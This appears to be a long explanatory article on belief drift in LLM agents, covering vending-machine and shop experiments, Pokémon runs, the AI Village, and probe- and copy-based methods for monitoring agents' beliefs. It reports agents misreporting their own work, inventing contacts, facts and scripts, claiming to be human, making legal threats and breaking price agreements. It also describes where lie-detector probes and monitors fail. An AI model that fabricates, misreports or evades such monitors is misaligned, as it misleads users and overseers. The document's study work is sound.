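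Other models reacted differently to the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It threatened legal action daily, eventually shortening the notice from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it reread a delivery email and noticed that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. It recovered without any new information, since it had already seen the email.

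Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context did not cause the breakdowns. Across nine models, the average day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average day the context filled up. These averages are weak evidence about individual runs. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the context was full, when the agent had begun to lose its oldest text, so forgetting may still have contributed. However, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could read more of its history, which is hard to explain if forgetting was the main cause.

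### A shopkeeper that claimed to be human

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop selling real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent set prices, kept notes and talked to customers on the workplace chat program Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, stocked the shelves.

On the afternoon of March 31, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't do that, it tried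 to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Another false belief ended the episode. After the agent noticed that it was April Fool's Day, its notes described a meeting in which security staff said that someone had modified it to think it was human, as a joke. No such meeting took place. The agent gave employees this explanation and went back to work.

The agent's messages and notes were recorded, but Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered. One possible explanation is that the model was role-playing, as described earlier. Having referred to a conversation with Sarah about restocking, it may have continued as the sort of character who would have had one, most likely a human shopkeeper. Its instructions called it the owner of the business, although they also said it was a digital agent. The story about a joke then let it become an AI again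 without contradicting anything it had said. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but a single episode is not enough to test it. The recovery also left a false record in the agent's notes, which the agent could have taken for fact in a later session.

A less dramatic failure in the same shop is probably more typical of agents at work. An employee asked why the agent gave Anthropic staff a discount when they made up nearly all of its customers. The agent said this was an excellent point and later announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

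### False beliefs in Pokémon games

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes a false belief that came from training. The independent developer Joel Zhang had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*, in which a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea instead, which isn't in the original game. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to hand it over.

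Zhang's program summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns, condensed the summaries every 1,000 turns and kept a list of goals. A false claim could therefore appear in both the goals and the summaries, which the Google report calls "context poisoning". Agreement between the goals and the summaries is therefore not independent evidence that a claim is true. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini reviewed the play and tried to point out hallucinations. But this reviewer read the same context as the player, and the report lists the reviewer as one of the causes of such fixations.

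For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this avoided several of the earlier hallucinations, but it may also have kept the model from using knowledge that would have helped.

Claude has also played *Pokémon Red* in a separate project run by David Hershey of Anthropic, which gives the model less help. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), an account by spectators, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building. The agent was convinced that items on the ground were worthless, but the key it needed was on the ground. It often failed to notice the key and usually dismissed it when it did. As with the island agent that never tried placing blocks, the belief kept the agent from taking the action that would have disproved it. The agent eventually picked up the key,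 for no reason the spectators could see.

In the same run, the agent spent about four days circling a gym and trying to get through its walls and roof, when it needed to cut down a tree to get in. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that it gave up, completed another part of the game, and came back more than 13,000 steps later, when it found the tree almost immediately. Its context had presumably lost most of the failed attempts by then, which may have helped. Hiding a model's earlier answers helped in the experiments with questions about videos.

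### A rejection that became an endorsement

In the AI Village, models from several companies each have a computer with internet access, share a group chat, and work on goals the organisers set. In late 2025, one goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that tells people which benefits they can claim, and the Claude agents began emailing charities about it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces what happened after the charity Heifer International turned them down.

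Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred from Heifer's polite refusal that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". The agents' claims became stronger as they wrote more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection and understood it correctly, but it eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

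Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim about social proof. Tekofsky suggests that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. But it may have written typical promotional claims regardless of what it believed about Heifer. A second round of emails, about a word game, makes this more likely. Within five to ten emails, most of the Claude agents were inventing facts, such as teachers who used the game in class, although no misread reply had prompted the inventions. Tekofsky does not report asking Opus 4.1, outside the email task, whether Heifer had adopted the tool. The answer would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

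The agents tried to send about 300 emails in these two rounds, most of which contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. The organisers then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. The agents stopped, but they may still have held the belief.

Two earlier episodes show more clearly how memory can sustain an error. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for an event, and every other agent came to believe it existed. The mistake took up more than eight hours. Tekofsky thinks o3 fills gaps with made-up placeholders and loses the label "made up" when its memory is compressed. o3's memory files show that it invents placeholders, but the loss of the label is an inference. It would be the same kind of loss that turned "may be flaky" into "is flaky".

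Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking buttons and recorded the failures in its memory as software bugs. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, these records led it to expect the next misclick to be a bug too. A failed click looks much the same whether the software or the agent's aim is at fault, so the records were hardly evidence for either. The agent spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help, and people had to intervene.

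### What later models did

The confusion over deliveries has probably become much rarer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the simulation that lasts a full simulated year, with late or failed deliveries and hostile suppliers. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in a competitive version, at $11,182. An agent that could not stock its machine would not get near that figure, although a high average does not rule out a bad run. The problem the article describes is that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and then undercut it, which looks more like a broken promise than a mistaken belief.

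The second phase of the office shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic's report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and it describes no failures in which the agent claimed to be human. It counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. For example, the agent had to look up a price or delivery time before quoting it. But the new models, tools and instructions overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate.

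The agent still accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on a name for its new AI manager, an employee said that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. The agent believed this, and after someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The AI manager did little to catch such mistakes. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same model as the agent and shared many of its blind spots. Similarly, Gemini's reviewer shared the player's context.

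False reports about the agent's own work have been the most persistent problem in these businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines, found that agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders. They usually corrected themselves when challenged, but an agent running on GPT-5 did not. It described a nonexistent script for filling Amazon shopping carts and, when asked for details, invented a name and a list of inputs for it. Even when threatened with shutdown, it offered only to stop using the script.

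Similar reports appeared in 2026. On April 10, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco under an agent named Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. According to an AI-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna made false statements about what it had done in the store. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (May 2026) quotes Andon Labs on another agent, which had ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When told that the staff couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. This agent misunderstood the kitchen from the start and revised its beliefs only as far as each correction required, so this was not a case of drift.

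Models that play Pokémon have improved too. In a race through *Pokémon Crystal*, Gemini 3 Pro finished the game when Gemini 2.5 Pro had won only four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory*. Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. It still formed false beliefs, but it abandoned failing approaches sooner. For example, it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt but got through the door on a later visit. Better vision was a large part of its success. Hershey had also given it new tools and let it press more buttons per turn, and no one seems to have run the older models with these changes.

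Claude damaged its own notes in more than one run. In an early run, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, it deleted its notes on a cave because it wrongly believed it had got through. More than a year later, a spectator recalled that Opus 4.6 had written down what an important switch looked like, then lost the description when it tidied its memory.

Tekofsky reports that in the Village, GPT-5.2 had not invented resources as o3 did, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks that would have stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro also referred to its surroundings as a simulation, and during a chess game it appeared to think that a person who needed coffee was operating its computer. Agents now catch some errors quickly. *The best lack all conviction* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer a comment on its blog, then reported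 13 minutes later that the comment was on Opus 4.5's blog. It labelled this its fourth "false completion", so this kind of mistake was evidently not rare.

### How common the failures are

These cases show that the failures can happen in realistic work, without an experimenter planting a false note, but they are very weak evidence of how often the failures happen. If a spectacular breakdown happens in one run out of 1,000, developers who carry out 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. People will write about that run and not about the runs in which nothing went wrong.

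Vending-Bench reports every run but has few of them. Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs failed to increase its net worth. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 5% to 85%. Even a newer model that succeeded in all five runs could have a true failure rate as high as 45%. The Village has only one continuing instance of each model, and Tekofsky points out that a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro might never have started blaming the software. She calls the events there "existence proofs", and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* likewise compares the Village to a field site.

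The closest thing to an incident rate comes from a search of 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Tekofsky had earlier reported no such case after dozens to hundreds of hours with each of 16 models, so casual observation evidently misses a lot.

But that rate measures deliberate fabrication, and the search would miss most false beliefs. An agent that has forgotten its data is made up does not intend to deceive anyone. Tekofsky also found no stated intention to lie behind the 300 emails about Heifer, even though over half of them contained false claims. Those emails came from a few agents doing one kind of task, so that figure does not generalise either.

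Andon Labs gives no failure rates for its vending-machine agents, and its monitoring would make them hard to calculate. The models that monitor the agents in real time receive only a short stretch of messages, and Andon Labs says they often cannot determine whether an agent's statement is true. A second model later processes longer stretches, but it can still miss a false claim if the log doesn't contain the evidence against it. At most sites, people also tried to trick the agents several times a day, which probably made failures more common than they would be in an ordinary shop.

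*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 collection of case studies, says that evidence is still limited about which failures emerge when agents run continuously. A useful estimate of how often these failures occur would require a sample of ordinary work not selected for being interesting, such as coding sessions donated by users, and a way to compare what the agent believed with what was true at the time.

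## What internal probes reveal about a changing belief

Comparing an agent's beliefs with the facts requires knowing what it believed. Its messages are unreliable evidence of this, since Opus 4.1 may have written that Heifer had adopted its tool without believing it. An internal probe uses the network's activity instead of the messages.

### How to train a probe

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They collected yes-or-no questions with undisputed answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the network's activity as it processed the answer. Supplying both answers also let them see how the model represents answers it would never give.

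Each recording is a long list of numbers, v, with a label saying whether the answer was true. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for which the score

φ = w·v + b

is high for true answers and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the score measures how far along it a recording lies. The researchers kept a tenth of the questions out of the training to check the result. Success on those questions shows that the probe works on similar questions in a similar setting, but a long conversation is a different setting.

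To follow the probe through a conversation, Lampinen and colleagues add up, over all the questions, the score of the true answer minus the score of the false one:

margin = Σ_i [φ(question i, true answer) − φ(question i, false answer)]

The table gives a worked example with invented scores for two questions. As in the study, the true answer to both is assumed to be "no".

| Question | Before: true, false | Difference | After: true, false | Difference |
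|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you experience qualia?" | +3, −2 | 5 | −2, +1 | −3 |
| "Do you have feelings?" | +2, −1 | 3 | +1, 0 | 1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −2 |

(Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) The margin falls from 8 to −2, so the probe now scores the false answers higher overall, though it still scores the true answer higher on the second question. Subtracting one score from the other also cancels any shift that affects both equally. One of the real conversations lowered the scores of true and false answers alike, which by itself would not have changed the margin.

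### Opposite day

In the first test, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and gives two examples, one of which is that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The probe separated true from false answers cleanly before this exchange, but afterwards it ranked false answers above true ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed.

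Gemma still had its scientific knowledge. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer that the conversation called for, which is ordinarily the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on the same questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the answers by the facts. This probe had to use something that stayed the same when the model was told to answer falsely.

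### Two conversations

The researchers then tested the new probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers placed both conversations in Gemma's context as if Gemma had written them, though it had not.

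The probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general facts in both conversations but became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way, as the table of its accuracy shows.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
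| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The probe's readings changed along with the model's answers, so they did not show that the model still represented the truth internally while stating something false. The chakras result is more convincing than the result about the model's experience, because some people would dispute that "no" is the true answer to a question about a model's experience.

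Who had written the conversation made little difference. The representations reversed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. Stories had a much weaker effect. The margin hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious.

The reversals could also be quick. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. In another test, the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an exchange where the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin recovered considerably but did not become positive. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but weaker changes. The 4-billion-parameter version changed very little, perhaps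 because it makes less use of its context.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the model's activity just before the answer that predicted whether the model would say "yes". With no conversation in the context, pushing the activity along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. This contradicts the belief dynamics model described earlier, in which a given push always changes the log odds by the same amount. The reversal did not occur after the consciousness conversation, so a successful test of steering in one long context does not show that it will work in another.

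### Belief, role or bad instrument

One explanation is that Gemma came to believe in chakras. Another, the role-play account, is that it was playing a character who believes in them. A third is that the probe may always have measured something that accompanies truth in short factual questions, rather than truth itself. The last two are compatible, because the probe could have been measuring what the current speaker would say is true.

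Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. Their best evidence is the scripted argument, since something that reverses whenever the other side speaks can hardly be called a belief. The weak effect of the stories supports role-play less than it seems to. A sensible reader doesn't change their mind about the sun because of a science-fiction story, so we would expect the same result if the model's beliefs were changing.

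In an older objection to probes themselves, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that a probe learns to predict labels, and people can only label statements whose truth is settled. Among such statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". A probe that tracked any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. The failure on negated sentences described earlier shows that this problem occurs in practice, and adding some negated sentences to the training data helped only a little. Probes trained on all the original data plus negated statements about companies were still only 53% to 60% accurate on negated science facts.

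Contrast-Consistent Search uses no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, with one high and the other low. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained this way met both requirements almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At two of the three layers they examined, the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A better version might avoid this problem, but as noted earlier, coherence alone cannot identify truth. Lampinen and colleagues found Contrast-Consistent Search less reliable than their own method. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

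Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that even an accurate probe may not detect what the model believes. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, and he will go on buying the wrong stocks. Similarly, a probe may extract the truth from activity that the model uses in a different way, and so fail the condition of use described earlier.

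### When truth and the expected answer come apart

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that makes both problems easy to see. The prompt tells a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either.

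Jayabahu scored the probes by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen example labelled 1 above a randomly chosen example labelled 0. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect reversal. For a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth on rival trials at the final layer. On rival trials the answer the game calls for is the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of that answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activity, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

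This shows that the true value could still be recovered, but it doesn't show that the model believed it. The prompt states the value, so the second probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. Pushing the model's activity along this probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so this looks like the uncle's case. In a Qwen model, a stronger push did change many answers, though it may only have favoured one answer over the other.

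The opposite-day test fits this pattern well, and training on both kinds of context fixed the problem there, as it did in Jayabahu's game. The same training did not prevent the reversal after the chakras conversation. Either the training removed one confusion and left others, or the conversation changed something that opposite day does not.

### Looking for the default belief under a persona

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, come closest to testing this, partly on the same Gemma model. They gave models one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked about facts that the persona would deny. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. Then they placed both the true and the false answer after the persona's instructions and checked which one the probe ranked higher. On the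 scale above, earlier probes scored anywhere from 0.12 to 0.93 on Gemma 3.

The researchers tested what those probes were detecting by using questions where the true answer lacked some other property that the false answer had. In one test, the instructions required an answer in square brackets, and the choices for the sum of 7 and 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". Most of the earlier probes scored "[11]" higher, so they were at least partly detecting whether an answer followed the instructions. Others gave the higher score to whichever answer was more likely in the context.

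The team then trained a probe on simple facts and on questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. It scored 0.90 on Gemma 3 under the personas and 0.98 on a larger Llama model. The probe could therefore still detect the assistant's original view while the model played someone who disagreed, which is good evidence for role-play in these cases. The probe was weakest on Harry Potter's world, where it scored only 0.69 on Gemma 3. Perhaps the model was trained on so much text about that world that the fictional facts are hard to separate from real ones.

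However, these tests used single questions after a one-line instruction. Nobody seems to have tried this probe on the chakras conversation, where Lampinen and colleagues' probe failed despite similar training. If it recovered the original answers there, that would be strong evidence against a complete change of belief.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured models' behavior as well as probe scores. They had models play historical figures, such as Darwin, and tested false claims that the figure would have believed. They presented a claim as the model's own statement, objected that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model defended it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. Prompting alone changed what the models said but changed the probe's scores little. The table shows the effects of three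 kinds of training on Llama-3.3-70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character speaking | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful data that makes a model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

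The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last one concerns different claims and its probe score covers only those that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Still, the first kind of training seems to have produced an act, while the last changed the model more deeply. The middle row is harder to classify because that model stood by its claims as firmly as the malicious one, but its probe score rose less than half as much.

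To apply the behavioural test to the chakras conversation, a researcher would tell the model that the role-play is over and then give it a task where the claim matters but nobody mentions it, such as advising someone who is ill. The claim should affect the advice if the model had come to believe it, but not if the model was only playing a role. If the advice stayed sound while the probe still ranked the false answers higher, the probe would be detecting something that the model does not act on.

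### A score that rises with repetition

A probe's output can change even when an agent only repeats itself. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on models' first answers to trivia questions and left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. The user then asked the model to answer again, without offering new information. When Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong answer both times, the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on average. The estimate also rose when the model switched to a correct answer the user had supplied, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct one.

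The probe seems to have tracked the answer the model was holding on to. After the user had argued for wrong answers, the probe's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "true", worked about as well as before (0.86). The rise with repetition also appeared in Llama-3-8B, but Tran could not confirm it on new questions in four other models. Such a rise would be a serious problem for anyone monitoring the coding agent, because its remark about the refund test could appear better founded each time the agent repeated it.

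### Following a belief through a story

A probe can also be trained to predict what the model would say, which avoids having to label anything as true. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B short stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence they asked how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far, from 0 to 10, and took an average weighted by the model's probability for each number:

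rating = (1/10) × Σ_i i × P(model answers i)

In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds some trapped creatures and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls, the sadness rating rises when he finds the creatures, and both reverse at the end.

The researchers then trained probes to predict these ratings from the activity at the end of each sentence, before the model had read any question about the story. On new stories, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is useful for agents because someone can follow a judgment through a text without interrupting to ask about it. Steering along the probes' directions also changed the ratings, but only when the researchers did it at several layers, so the model uses this information to some extent. Steering towards sadness tended to raise anger too.

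The probes' raw scores differed systematically from the model's own ratings. Bigelow and colleagues largely corrected this with isotonic regression, which converts raw scores into ratings by fitting a curve that never falls. A monitor would need the same correction before treating a score of 0.8 as 80% confidence. But the correction never reverses the order of scores, so it could not repair a probe that ranks false answers above true ones, as happened after the chakras conversation.

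The probes were also tested on stories much like their training stories, and a story's mood is not a fact that the model could be wrong about. Because the probes predict the model's answers, they would miss any belief that those answers do not express.

### Long contexts

These stories were only about a dozen sentences long, whereas an agent's context can be as long as a book. *Telling FIBS (2026)* includes tests of probes on longer texts, which range from 5,493 to 190,011 tokens with a median of about 54,000. In one test, a model states a value, reads a long document or the log of a coding agent, and then has to recall a detail. In another, the model answers a factual question, analyses a long passage, and is then asked whether its first answer was a lie.

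Agents need tests this long, but the instructions in these two tell the model either to be honest or to deceive. A high score would show that a probe can still detect a deliberate lie after a hundred pages. An agent that has sincerely come to think a software test is flaky isn't lying, so a probe could score perfectly on both and still miss the change in belief. A suitable test would let a belief change during a long task, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes not, and compare the probe's output with what the agent did next, but no such test seems to exist yet.

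### What a monitor could infer

If a probe's score for "the refund test is flaky" rises over the coding agent's afternoon, a monitor can infer that the agent's context has changed how the model processes the claim. The monitor cannot tell from the score whether the agent found good evidence, started playing the role of an engineer who has already investigated, or just repeated itself. The rise is a reason to check the logs, and perhaps to delay the merge until someone has done so.

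A steady or reassuring probe score supports even weaker conclusions. After the chakras conversation, a monitor that intervened only when the model represented its own claims as false would have let the false claims through. Checking that the probe still worked on general facts would not have revealed the problem, because scores on those facts stayed normal while scores on the relevant claims reversed. Control questions have to concern the subject the agent is working on, and someone has to know their answers independently.

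A second probe helps mainly by showing when a reading is uncertain. Jayabahu trained a separate probe for each of several prompts given to a Llama model and compared these with a single probe kept fixed across prompts. For one prompt, both probes scored perfectly on truthful answers, but on deceptive answers one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Without labelled examples of deception, a monitor could not have chosen between them.

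In tests designed for lie detection, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that probes performed better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Another model that read those 13 models' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. The paper concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

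Probes also require access to the network's activity, which for most commercial agents only the developer has. Once trained, they take little compute to run and add nothing to the agent's context, so they are useful for deciding when to look more closely. But a probe's score alone should not be treated as enough evidence that an agent's belief has or hasn't changed.

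## Detecting drift by questioning copies of the agent

Unlike a probe, a test question works on any agent that accepts text, but asking about a belief can change it. If someone interrupts the coding agent to ask whether the refund test is flaky, the agent may open the log of a failed run that it would otherwise have ignored and correct its error before anyone has measured it. The question can also reinforce the error, because a "yes" stays in the agent's context, and the Gemma experiment showed that models tend to keep answers they can see.

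Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, get around this by questioning a copy. A model's weights don't change during a session, so nearly everything that sets one session apart from another is in the text of its context. Giving that text to the same model produces a second agent in the same state, apart from the randomness in how it picks words. The procedure has three steps:

1. Save the agent's context at a chosen point.
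2. Add a test question to the copy, after a sentence telling the model to set the coding task aside for a moment.
3. Record the answer and discard the copy.

Questioning a copy of the agent keeps the question and answer out of the original session. A tester can also make many copies from the same point in the session and ask each a single question, so that no answer influences the next.

### The drift gap

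To get a baseline for answers given after a long session, Ding and colleagues asked the same model the same questions after filler, which was meaningless text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (abandoned the manner of a trained assistant) to 3 (kept to it), without being told which text had come before. For example, when asked for its favourite programming language, one model answered after the filler that it had no preferences, which scored 3, but chose Python after a coding session, which scored 0.

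For n questions,

drift gap = (1/n) × Σ_i (control score on question i − session score on question i)

Suppose a model scores 3 on all 25 questions after the filler, for a control score of 3.00. After the session, it scores 0 on six questions and still scores 3 on the other nineteen. Its session score is 57/25, or 2.28, and the gap is 3.00 − 2.28 = 0.72. The gap would also be 0.72 if eighteen answers had each dropped by one point, so the same gap can come from a few complete reversals or from small changes in most answers. In Ding and colleagues' main example session, the gap averaged 0.72 over twelve points.

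### A change that comes early and survives compaction

The 57 sessions came from 29 people who donated records of their real work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest session had 2,484 user messages, and 42 sessions included at least one compaction.

Ding and colleagues compared 23 models by giving each the same session, in which the agent had taken 9,643 steps. They relied mainly on five questions about the model as a programmer. In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after the filler. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost zero for Claude Opus 4.1. A Claude model had produced the session, so the models from other companies were reading another model's work as if it were their own. The comparison does not show how far those models would drift in their own sessions.

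Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterwards. Most copies received only about 30,000 characters of context, which could hide a gradual effect, but a repeat with untruncated text gave the same pattern. Compaction made little difference, with an average change in the gap of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

Another test by Ding and colleagues helps explain these results. They replaced the session with shuffled text from real sessions, or with an unrelated session, and the gaps were of comparable size. The models were evidently reacting to being in the middle of a coding job, whichever job it was. A summary of coding work is still text about coding work, so compaction probably would not undo the effect. "Drift" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, because it suggests that a particular history gradually pulled the model away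 from where it began.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but scores from judges in five model families differed even on the gap's direction, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. The differences between models are more reliable. Judges from every family found larger gaps in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A simple count of features such as length and phrases like "as an AI" also showed a shift after real sessions. Newer models still vary widely, and in tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 while GPT-6 had almost none.

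These changes are in how the models answer, not in what they believe about the world. A model that now names Python as its favourite language may be no more mistaken than before. The models still identified themselves correctly, and nearly all of them had a gap close to zero on factual control questions. This is only mildly reassuring, because a change may affect only claims related to the session, as in the chakras conversation.

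As a remedy, Ding and colleagues also tried inserting a short exchange before the question, which brought nearly all the models close to the top score. But the exchange includes a reminder that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is the answer the judge rewards. The equivalent for a factual belief would be to tell the coding agent that the refund test is sound and then ask whether it is.

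### Asking copies about facts

A tester can apply the method to a claim such as "the refund test is flaky" by saving the agent's context at several points and asking copies from each point how probable the claim is. Whether the probability should rise or fall from one point to the next depends on what happened in between.

| Between the two copies | The belief should | Failure otherwise |
|---|---|---|
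| The user asks "are you sure?" | stay the same | brittleness |
| The software compacts the history | stay the same | drift |
| A log shows that the passing run used old code | fall | entrenchment |

The control needs more thought. A copy that has read only filler knows nothing about the refund test, so comparing it with the working agent would count everything the agent had legitimately learned as drift. A better control is a fresh copy that receives the evidence without the agent's commentary, meaning the tool results and the messages from colleagues, but not the agent's own remarks or summaries. Then

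unjustified change = P(claim | whole session) − P(claim | evidence alone)

In the earlier example of repeated reruns, the agent was 98% confident by step 20, when the evidence justified only 67%. If the fresh copy weighs the evidence properly, its confidence will be 31 percentage points lower than the agent's.

This formula does not require anyone to work out the right probability, but it has limitations. If the model misreads coin tosses or test results in the same way each time, both copies will make the same error and the difference will be zero. The comparison would also miss the agent's worst mistake, never opening the logs, because the fresh copy would not have them either. And the working agent may be the better informed of the two, if its commentary contains a sound calculation that the fresh copy fails to repeat.

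The two copies should also have contexts of similar length, so that length doesn't explain a difference between their answers. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Models scored 0.778 when they received the final request in a single message, but 0.469 when the request kept changing over a long conversation. In a conversation with just as many turns, where the user gave the final request at the start and afterwards only confirmed it, they scored 0.734, so length accounts for only a small part of the drop.

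Copies should also run in the same software as the original. Yi and Song (2026) report in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* that the software around a model can change what an agent comes to believe about its environment, even with the same model, task and environment. A copy questioned in a plain chat window might therefore answer differently from the working agent. If the copy has tools, it also needs a duplicate of the project's files, or it may merge code into the shop's live version during the test.

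### The Martingale Score

Comparing two copies gives a result for one claim. With many claims, a tester can look for a pattern in the changes. He and colleagues build their Martingale Score on the martingale property, by which a good reasoner's present belief should not predict which way that belief will move. They fit a straight line through the changes:

change in belief = β₀ + M × earlier belief + error

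The slope M is the score. If b_i is the earlier belief in claim i, Δ_i is its change, and a bar marks an average over all the claims, then

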